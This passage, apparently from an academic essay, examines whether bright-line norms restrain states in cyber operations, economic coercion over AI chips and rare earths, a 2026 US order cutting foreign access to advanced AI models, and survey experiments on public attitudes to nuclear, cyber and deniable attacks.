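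War removes most reasons for caution towards the enemy, which makes Ukraine the best test of the third reading. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, judged Russia's disruptive operations less decisive, and Ukrainians more resilient, than people had feared. Hackers disabled satellite modems on the first day of the invasion, and in December 2023 they took Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers, offline for several days. Neither attack changed the course of the war. However, this could reflect strong defences rather than weak weapons, because Ukraine had years of practice and a great deal of foreign help. Russia may also have preferred to keep some networks running so that it could spy on them.

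A dataset of completed operations cannot show why states held back, because it does not include the attacks that governments considered and rejected. Researchers would also need to estimate the worst each intruder could have done with the access it had. If states often held access that could have done serious damage and left it unused, weakness would be a poor explanation for their restraint. Researchers would also need records of internal debates, like the private remarks Tannenwald used to study the nuclear taboo. In those records, we would expect officials who believed in a norm to call some attacks wrong even when nobody could retaliate, and cautious officials to talk mainly about retaliation.

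AI may provide a third kind of evidence, since it is already making parts of some intrusions cheaper and faster. If attacks have stayed mild because cyber weapons are weak, severity scores should rise as the tools improve, for attacks on strong and weak rivals alike. If caution has held governments back, scores should rise mainly for attacks on countries that can't retaliate. If a norm has held them back, scores should rise least, and governments caught carrying out a severe attack should deny it or make excuses rather than defend it as legitimate.

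### What the law counts as force

Fischerkeller and Harknett base their ceiling on international law. The UN Charter forbids the use of force and allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack. In 1986 the World Court, ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, distinguished armed attacks from lesser incidents by their "scale and effects". The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of legal experts first published in 2013 at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, uses the same phrase for cyber operations. It classifies a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

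The test is clear when people die or machines break. The experts agreed that Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was also an armed attack. The test is much less clear when an operation wipes a bank's records or closes a stock exchange. For such cases the manual lists factors to weigh, including how severe, immediate and direct the harm was. Governments weigh them differently. France said in 2019 that an operation might be a use of force without causing physical damage. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, while most states think only the gravest uses justify responding with force.

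Judging by effects also leaves two gaps. An intruder who gains the ability to black out a city but has not used it is treated much like a spy, because the intrusion has caused no effects. Small operations can also add up without any one of them qualifying as an armed attack. In 2021 NATO leaders tried to close the second gap by declaring that cyber operations might together amount to an armed attack, but they did not say how many it would take, so rivals have to guess.

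### The pledge on commercial spying

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise came after American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions. It did not cover ordinary espionage. The G20 endorsed the same rule that November.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped by roughly 90 percent in two years. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, and Xi was tightening his control over the military and punishing corruption. The pledge cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped to keep the numbers down.

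The agreement did not last. In November 2018, amid a trade war, a senior US National Security Agency official said that China had gone well beyond its limits. A month later, American prosecutors charged two hackers, whom they linked to Chinese intelligence, with stealing from more than 45 technology companies.

The pledge distinguished thefts by their purpose, which investigators can seldom determine. Plans for a fighter jet are useful both to an air force and to the company that builds its aircraft, so a government can steal them and claim a military reason. To show a commercial purpose, investigators had to wait until the stolen design appeared in a competitor's product or somebody talked. The threat of sanctions gave China a strong reason to comply in 2015, but that reason weakened after Washington imposed tariffs anyway.

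### The UN norms and the power grid

Also in 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law. They also should not let hackers operate from their territory, and should not harm the emergency teams that respond to attacks.

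The General Assembly called on all states to follow these norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and others later linked the hackers to Russian military intelligence. A second blackout hit Kyiv a year later, and in 2017 the same group released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread far beyond Ukraine and did about $10 billion of damage. Western governments responded with public blame, sanctions and indictments, mostly years later.

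Diplomacy continued regardless, and in 2018 Russia won a resolution that opened the talks on norms to every UN member. According to *Die empirische Cyberkonfliktlandschaft von 2000–2019*, a German study, the United States and its allies voted against it because they suspected Russia and other autocracies of seeking approval for censorship at home. All members nevertheless endorsed the eleven norms in 2021. By Legro's measures, the infrastructure norm has wide concordance, since states keep affirming it, but weak durability, since its most flagrant violator has faced few consequences.

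China's recent intrusions are harder to judge because they cause no damage. In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group it calls Volt Typhoon had broken into American infrastructure, including on the Pacific island of Guam, which has large US bases. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had targeted communications, energy, transport and water systems and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China publicly denied any involvement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If so, Beijing wanted the access to serve as a warning it could deny.

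A different Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into telephone networks. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies among the victims. The hackers collected call records, listened to some conversations and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. This was a major intelligence success. It broke neither of the 2015 promises, because it did not damage the networks and its purpose was not commercial.

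A ban on intrusions into a short list of networks, including power grids, would cover Volt Typhoon, whatever the group meant to do in those networks. Neither of the main rivals has shown much interest in such a ban. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to Moscow.

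## The record of economic coercion

States have not drawn a bright line against economic coercion, even though its source is harder to hide than a hacker's employer. A government that bans an export has to publish the ban before its companies can obey it. This suggests that uncertainty about who is responsible is not the main obstacle to a bright line. States use economic pressure more and more freely, and since 2022 the United States and China have used it against each other over the materials and machines that AI needs.

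### Hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why a few states can use economic coercion so easily. Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where everybody else already is. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Connecting its more than 11,000 member institutions directly to one another would take about 60 million links, whereas a hub needs one link for each member.

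A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used secret subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's American data centre, and the public learned of it only in 2006. In March 2012, under pressure from Washington, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved over the next two years, though a European oil embargo that began at about the same time also contributed.

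Besides the hub itself, a state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compared SWIFT with the internet, where American law let the government collect data from companies but gave it few ways to make them cut foreigners off.

The hubs of AI are even more concentrated than SWIFT. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Both rely on American technology, so American law can reach them. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also produces 99 percent of primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

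Disconnection from SWIFT has also come closer than any other economic weapon to having a declared line against its use. In January 2015 Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, said that if the West disconnected Russian banks, Russia's reaction would be "without limits". When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, called disconnection a "financial nuclear weapon". The day after he spoke, Western governments agreed to disconnect selected Russian banks, sparing those that handled payments for Russian gas. Disconnection had looked all-or-nothing, but it could be done in degrees. On 27 February President Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert, citing hostile economic measures as well as aggressive statements by NATO leaders. But he was already at war, and he did nothing that matched Medvedev's threat.

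### How often states do it

The Threat and Imposition of Sanctions dataset, built by political scientists, lists 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a state threatened or imposed economic sanctions, or about two a month. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which economists started in 2020, covers only imposed sanctions and lists 1,325 cases between 1950 and 2022.

In the Global Sanctions Data Base, the share of trade embargoes has fallen, while the shares of financial sanctions and travel bans have risen. Sanctions in the database succeeded more often until the mid-1990s and less often afterwards, but this measure of success relies largely on official statements, which probably overstate what the sanctioner achieved. The American sanctions list has grown fastest, from 912 designations in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, by the US Treasury's count.

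These figures undercount the pressure that matters most for AI. They seldom include export controls on chips, and they miss much of the pressure China applies because China often denies it. For example, Norwegian salmon faced new health inspections in China after the Norwegian Nobel committee honoured a Chinese dissident in 2010, and Lithuanian goods disappeared from China's customs system in 2021 after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius. The totals also grow partly because later editions add older cases that earlier ones missed. Still, no plausible correction would make economic coercion rare.

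### Chips and rare earths since 2022

The exchange over chips and minerals has had at least five points where a threshold might have appeared.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The United States had previously aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind, but three weeks before the controls the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Neither side acted as though the controls had crossed a line. China protested, complained to the World Trade Organization in December and waited until mid-2023 to require export licences for gallium and germanium.

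The 2022 rule set a precise limit based on how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon sold China a version with slower connections. Washington rewrote the limit a year later to cover that version, and China responded within days by announcing licence requirements for graphite exports.

In December 2024 the Biden administration widened the chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This was the first change in kind, because China's earlier rules had required licenses for exports to all countries rather than banning exports to one. Washington did not treat the ban as a threshold either.

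In April 2025 China answered President Trump's new tariffs by requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Within weeks, a shortage of rare-earth magnets forced a Ford factory in Chicago to close for a week. The United States responded by halting sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again in July after talks.

The United States and China came closest to recognising a limit in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese material, a power the United States had long claimed over chips. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each government suspended its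 newest measure for a year.

Each side seems to have decided that the other had gone too far. But the truce listed measures to suspend without naming any kind of act that both would avoid. It also undid only the latest step. China still requires the April licences, according to Global Rift, and the United States kept its chip controls. Rare-earth shipments remain far below pre-trade-war levels, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). As with salami tactics, the steps left in place became the starting point for the next dispute.

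### Where things stand in late 2026

Washington has since both loosened and tightened its own limit. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of some chips to China. It also required applicants to list remote users with parent companies in China and seven other places, which let the government see who was using the chips.

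On 16 November the United States tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Under the new rule, five countries need licences for advanced chips, except for data centres that American companies run there. Foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected such rentals to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for certain access as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

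China's language has hardened. In June, its commerce ministry only urged the United States to correct its practices (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In November, the ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, and the foreign ministry called the U.S. chip export rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

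Its actions have not. On 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). It had already extended the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls to 10 January, when the wider truce expires. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University as saying Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". The dates support this reading, because unless Beijing renews them, both suspensions will lapse before the 90 days for foreign data centres run out in mid-February.

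Beijing may also be waiting because it cannot tell what the American limit is. The November rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, and after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The Commerce Department, which issued the rule, said pointedly that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Trump said one side of the quarrel wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. A researcher at China's commerce ministry told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while the United States made up its mind. It is easy to tell which government imposed an economic measure, but it can be much harder to tell whether its leader meant it as a signal.

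### Why the norm is weak

In 1945 Brazil proposed that the UN Charter's ban on force also cover economic measures, but the San Francisco conference rejected the idea. In 1970 the General Assembly declared by consensus that no state may use economic measures to make another give up its sovereign rights. The Assembly put similar words into a charter of economic rights in 1974, but six states voted against it, including the United States, Britain and West Germany, which were among the states best able to apply such pressure. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the World Court found that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention.

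Votes on the American embargo of Cuba show that a large majority alone achieves little. In 2024, 187 states condemned the embargo and only the United States and Israel voted against. The embargo continued, and a year later American lobbying had cut the majority to 165. By Legro's measures, the norm against economic coercion has existed formally for a long time but has not survived a serious challenge, and it lacks concordance among the states whose agreement matters most.

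Trade law contains the largest gap. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in some circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". The United States reads "it considers" to mean that each government judges for itself. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel disagreed and held that panels may check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels ruled against American steel tariffs on that basis. The United States appealed to a body that has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, largely because Washington blocked the appointment of judges, so the rulings have no effect. The United States also told China that the WTO could not review the chip controls.

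AI makes the exception easier to invoke, because nearly every advanced chip has a plausible military use. The article, drafted in the 1940s, gives weapons and nuclear materials as examples, which a customs officer could identify.

Coercion is even harder to define. If one country doubles its tariff on another's steel, this is ordinary protection when the aim is to help its own steelmakers and coercion when the aim is to change the other country's foreign policy, and many governments want both. The 2015 pledge against commercial spying failed because of the same difficulty. Chip controls are harder to classify because they may not come with a demand. A coercer wants the rival to change its behaviour and would lift the measure if it did. Under Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, China could do nothing to end the controls, so they look more like an attempt to weaken it.

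The harm also builds slowly and looks like ordinary misfortune. An AI model that a Chinese laboratory could not train leaves no visible damage. The victim's own choices contribute to the harm, and it may even gain in the long run if it builds its own industry, as Chinese experts predict in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has reasons to sound confident, but the possibility of a long-run gain makes it harder to say how much damage the export controls have done, and so what reply would be proportionate.

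### What does restrain states

The clearest limit on economic coercion protects food, medicine and humanitarian relief. In the 1990s UN sanctions on Iraq contributed to widespread hunger and disease, and outrage over them changed how governments design sanctions. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from all its asset freezes, with 14 votes in favour and none against. American law has exempted most food and medicine since 2000. Banks often refuse legal payments for these goods because they fear violating sanctions by mistake, so the exemptions protect people less than their wording suggests. Even so, states accepted a rule based on a category of goods, which is easier to recognise than one based on the amount of pressure or the motive behind it.

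The European Union has tried to define economic coercion. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the Union or a member state change a particular decision. The European Commission has up to four months to investigate, and the member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion took place. If talks fail, the Union can respond with tariffs or restrictions on services, investment and access to public contracts.

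In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that had opposed his demand for Greenland, and French President Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. The instrument may have helped, but stock markets had also fallen and NATO was offering him talks. The instrument's definition of coercion fit this case unusually well because Trump stated his demand in public. It would do little against a state that attributed the same tariff to national security, or against a cut-off that ended within six months.

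Fear of retaliation has done more to restrain economic coercion. The United States suspended its blacklist extension when China threatened the supply of rare earths, and China has so far left its minerals ban suspended. This resembles the mutual caution that may explain restraint in cyberspace. Such caution protects only countries that control a hub of their own, which Lithuania does not.

A state may also hold back to avoid driving customers away, a danger Farrell and Newman noted in discussing overuse. Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stalled for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then paid for a mine in Australia and cut its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade.

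A simple calculation suggests whom this protects. Suppose that a dependent country gives the state that controls the hub influence worth 3 a year, that the dependence shrinks by 5 percent a year as alternatives grow, and that next year's influence counts for 0.9 of this year's. The influence is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 21. If a cut-off raises the rate of decline to 20 percent a year, the remaining influence is worth about 11. The cut-off is therefore worthwhile only if it gains the state more than about 10, which is over three years of influence at the initial rate.

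If a rival is already leaving at 20 percent a year and a cut-off would speed that up to 25 percent, the cut-off reduces influence by only about 1.5. Fear of losing customers should therefore protect allies much better than rivals. That fear also weakens every year that a rival works towards independence, so the United States has less to lose from each new chip rule than from the one before.

### Cutting off a model

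In the summer of 2026 the United States used its power over an AI hub against its allies as well. On 12 June the AI company Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic could not immediately separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Officials feared that the models would help people carry out cyberattacks. About two weeks later they let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

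Export law thus gave Washington the chokepoint it lacked over the internet when Farrell and Newman wrote. The Biden administration announced controls on the most advanced closed models in January 2025 (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, 2025), but the next administration never enforced them. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June order an escalation in the use of export controls.

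In this embargo, unlike others, users lost the models within hours, everybody knew who had given the order, and the service had clearly stopped.

| | Advanced chips | Rented computing | Models run by their developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer keeps | Every chip already delivered | Its own data and software | Nothing but past answers |
| When the harm begins | Over months or years | When the operator closes the account | At once |
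| Can outsiders see a complete cut-off? | Yes, from the published rule | Yes, if the rule is public | Yes, from the service itself |
| Can a state restrict it by degrees? | Yes, by speed and number | Yes, by amount | Yes, by speed, quality or release date |

The last row is the hard case. A government that wanted to avoid an outcry could have AI providers serve foreign customers more slowly, which the customers might blame on busy servers, or give them each new model six months late. "No complete cut-off" could become a bright line while governments shifted to these quieter forms of pressure, as they did with SWIFT when they disconnected some Russian banks and kept others connected.

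Even an unmistakable act becomes forbidden only when enough people condemn it, and the reaction in June was mild. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said that Europe was "not a security risk" and needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Its first response was to try to depend less on American models, which would in time remove the need for a norm. Four months later, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, still traced Europe's desire for its own AI to the shutdown. Two weeks without a new model is a nuisance, and nobody suffered visibly enough to start a campaign. The reaction might be different if hospitals came to depend on such a model.

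Existing practice offers parts of a possible rule. Humanitarian exemptions already protect hospitals as a category, and the November chip rule gives data centres 90 days' notice. Governments could agree not to order a model withdrawn from another country's hospitals, emergency services or power companies without similar notice. A breach would be easy to detect and attribute, unlike most uses of AI power.

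The United States would object that 90 days is far too long if a model turns out to be dangerous, and the security exception would then return. The Commission's complaint suggests narrowing that exception by requiring a government that acts on safety grounds to withdraw the model both at home and abroad, since a model too dangerous for a hospital in Lyon is also too dangerous for one in Ohio. Anthropic's shutdown met this test because it covered everyone, but the order behind it did not, nor did the decision to restore American firms' access first.

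## Survey experiments: which weapons people treat as off limits

An act is unlikely to become forbidden if the public doesn't mind it. Researchers have described hypothetical attacks to thousands of citizens, and to some future military officers, and asked what they would support. Much of this work began as a test of the nuclear taboo, but it also bears on AI because it shows whether people object to an attack's effects or to the kind of weapon used.

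### What a survey can isolate

In the simplest survey experiment, everyone reads the same story except for one detail, which researchers assign at random. Half might read that hackers shut down a power plant and half that a bomb did, with the same damage either way. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, politics and temperament, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the weapon. A conjoint experiment varies several details at once. Each person judges many randomly assembled versions, and researchers estimate the separate effect of each detail.

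Unlike leaders in a real crisis, respondents are told things that leaders would have to guess, such as how many people a strike will kill, and nobody is campaigning to change their minds. Because they also won't make the decision, their answers are better evidence about the pressure on leaders than about what leaders believe. That pressure can matter, as it did for Eisenhower, who faced a taboo he did not share. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views on foreign policy and public opposition made military officers warier of recommending force.

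### The price of a nuclear strike

In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the experiment that started the current debate. They asked about 750 Americans how the United States should destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory, and kept the expected civilian deaths the same for a nuclear and a conventional strike. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about 39 percent when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70 percent, and to about half when it fell to 45 percent. The main reason people gave for opposing nuclear use was fear that it would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States.

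Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with a harder case, modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. In their scenario, the United States is fighting Iran and can either continue a ground war that will kill 20,000 of its soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end the war. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the deadlier strike if the president ordered it.

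Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in a study published in 2020, adding questions about ethics and international law. They concluded that norms against targeting civilians constrain American opinion considerably. Goddard and Larkin note that support for nuclear use also fell in other experiments when people heard about its disadvantages. These results show that many people hold a norm but don't apply it until somebody reminds them, though they don't show that the earlier answers were wrong. This gives campaigners and lawyers some influence in a crisis, but it also gives some to people who avoid mentioning the norm.

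In the largest of these studies, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues (2026) gave the Iran scenario to 2,957 Americans in 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers the bomb would save. When the story mentioned no military deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a bomb that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent.

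If nobody becomes less willing to use the bomb as more soldiers are at risk, these figures divide the public into three groups. Roughly one person in seven would accept the smaller strike with no soldiers' lives mentioned, and half would refuse it even to save 40,000 soldiers. The remaining 36 percent or so would accept it if it saved enough soldiers. A taboo in the strict sense would hold however many soldiers were at risk, so it describes at most half of the people surveyed. More than a fifth preferred the bomb even when it would save only 100 soldiers and kill at least 1,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

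Support was lower than in 2017, when a majority backed the smaller strike with 20,000 soldiers at stake. This is only weak evidence that the taboo has strengthened, because the researchers recruited participants differently for the two surveys.

Slovic and colleagues then offered the 100,000 strike as a third choice to people who had been choosing between the ground war and the two-million strike. Total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, and one person who switched called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain." Schelling's rule of "no nuclears" is vulnerable to this kind of comparison, because an adviser can win support for a terrible option without arguing for it by presenting it beside a much worse one.

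Attitudes to punishment predicted the answers better than party did. The researchers counted how many of eight views each person held on matters such as the death penalty, abortion and gun ownership. Among people who held five or more, about 47 percent of Democrats and of Republicans chose the 100,000 strike, although Republicans overall were twice as likely as Democrats to choose it. Restraint in a crisis may therefore depend a good deal on the temperament of whoever holds office.

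### Six weapons and one factory

The nuclear experiments usually compare one weapon with one alternative. Allison and colleagues compared six weapons in a conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. In the scenario, Japan is at war with China and Russia, and the United States is considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths. Each person rated twenty strikes, in ten pairs, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval).

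| Change to the proposed strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 (may be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
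| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Each figure holds the other details constant. Switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". By these estimates, a conventional strike on a Russian factory that killed a massive number of people would score about 2.3 for approval, and a nuclear strike that killed only some would score about 1.9. Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties matter most, and 71 percent of respondents called casualties very important to their choice, while 58 percent said the same of the weapon. But the estimates suggest that people rely on the type of weapon more than they realise.

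When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear strike had weaker odds, people chose the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time. This is a much stronger aversion to nuclear use than Press, Sagan and Valentino found. The longer list of alternatives may explain part of the difference. The choice of enemy may also explain part of it, since Russia and China, unlike al-Qaeda, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

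Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the ranking, however. About 87 percent of respondents expected China to hit back hard after a conventional strike and about 88 percent after a chemical one, yet they approved of the conventional strike far more. The researchers did not ask how bad the retaliation would be, so people may still have feared a nuclear reply more than the others.

A bigger weakness is that deaths were described in words, not numbers. People who read that a nuclear weapon will kill "some" people may picture many more deaths than those who read the same about a cyberattack, so part of the weapon's apparent effect may come from imagined deaths. The 2013 experiment avoided this by stating equal numbers of deaths for both strikes, and most people still preferred the conventional strike when both were equally likely to work. That supports the idea that the category of weapon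 matters by itself, though it also suggests that the effect is smaller than the conjoint figures imply.

Cyberattacks were the most popular option, but only narrowly. They were clearly more popular than conventional strikes only when they killed "some" people, with a lead of 0.17. With "many" or "a massive amount" of deaths, the lead shrank to almost nothing, though the evidence for the drop is borderline. People may like hacking because they think of it as bloodless, and stop liking it when it kills people. Even so, the results offer little hope of a public taboo on cyberattacks, and Allison and colleagues call the outlook for cyber arms control "particularly bleak".

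### When the attack comes from a keyboard

People who favour hacking an enemy might still be furious when an enemy hacks them. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in a study published in 2019. In the design Schneider (2018) presented, Americans read about an attack on a US power plant. The attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout, which made nine versions. The researchers then asked about support for air strikes in return.

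*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) summarises the finding that people were less likely to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects, even when those effects included fallout. This is a kind of firebreak, but it differs from the legal threshold, which the *Tallinn Manual* bases on scale and effects. A government could therefore have a legal right to answer a hacked power plant with missiles and find that its own voters thought missiles excessive.

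Nobody is sure why people make the distinction. Hedgecock and Sukin note that cyber and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological reactions, so lower fear of hacking can't be the whole explanation. Their experiment varied the weapon, its effects, how certain the government was of the culprit, and how soon it knew. They argue that certainty and timing have the largest effect on support for retaliation. If so, people may be more lenient towards hacking partly because the culprit is in doubt, and better attribution would narrow the gap.

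The leniency does not amount to a fixed limit. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but the pressure for a harsher response grows with the damage. Atherton, in *Ladder Theory Part II*, quotes the conclusion that there is "no bright line between a severe and a less-severe attack." A government that promised to treat hacking as war above some amount of damage would be choosing a threshold with no special meaning to its citizens. At the mild end, Hedgecock and Sukin cite work showing that people prefer restraint when the attack is election interference, which is close to what an AI-run influence campaign would be.

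### What deniability buys

Two groups of researchers have studied attackers who hide or deny responsibility. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, most of whom will soon be army officers. The cadets read about an armed attack or a cyberattack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, a group sponsored by Iran or a group with no named sponsor. The story included no denial, so the attack was deniable because of how it happened or who carried it out.

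Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense. They found that 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5 percent after an armed attack. Much of that gap comes from how they define escalation. Answering a cyberattack with force counts, but answering an armed attack with force does not, and cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had no response available that counted as escalation. To account for this, the researchers compared the answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by the sponsored group, 54 percent escalated, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent escalated, compared with 29 percent expected by chance. A difference remains after this comparison, but it is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

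The finding about intensity has stronger support. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the sponsored group did, only 7 percent wanted one. In that version, 71 percent of cadets thought the group's ties to Iran were strong, but they still chose to punish somebody else. One cadet reasoned that Americans would look "in the wrong" if they hit Iran without being able to prove its role. The firebreak around hacking was also incomplete, since a third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to answer with force. However, this cyberattack had killed soldiers, which real ones almost never do.

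Chase Bloch and Roseanne McManus tested how the American public responds to spoken denials. In their scenario, naval ships attack American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sink two. Every respondent saw evidence of who did it. Half then read that the accused government claimed responsibility, and half that it denied involvement. The figures come from the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*. The last column uses a scale from 0 to 100 that combines support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war.

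| Accused government | Evidence against it | Respondents | Effect of denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Independent observers | 954 | −13.7 |
| Qatar | Independent observers | 477 | −20.4 |
| Iran | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and news investigations | 492 | −3.0 (may be chance) |

A one-sentence denial lowered support for escalation against Iran, even though most Americans distrust its government, and it worked better for Qatar, which they distrust less. Support for air strikes on Iran fell by about a fifth. The effect mostly disappeared when the evidence was overwhelming, and doubt about who was responsible seems to have been the main reason denial worked in the other two versions. A victim can therefore weaken a denial by publishing proof. But victims of hacking often withhold their best proof because it would reveal how they obtained it,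 and that secrecy helps the attacker.

A calmer public can weaken restraint. If denial reduces the punishment for crossing a line, governments have less reason to respect the line, and the small steps of salami tactics become less risky.

### No AI in the questions

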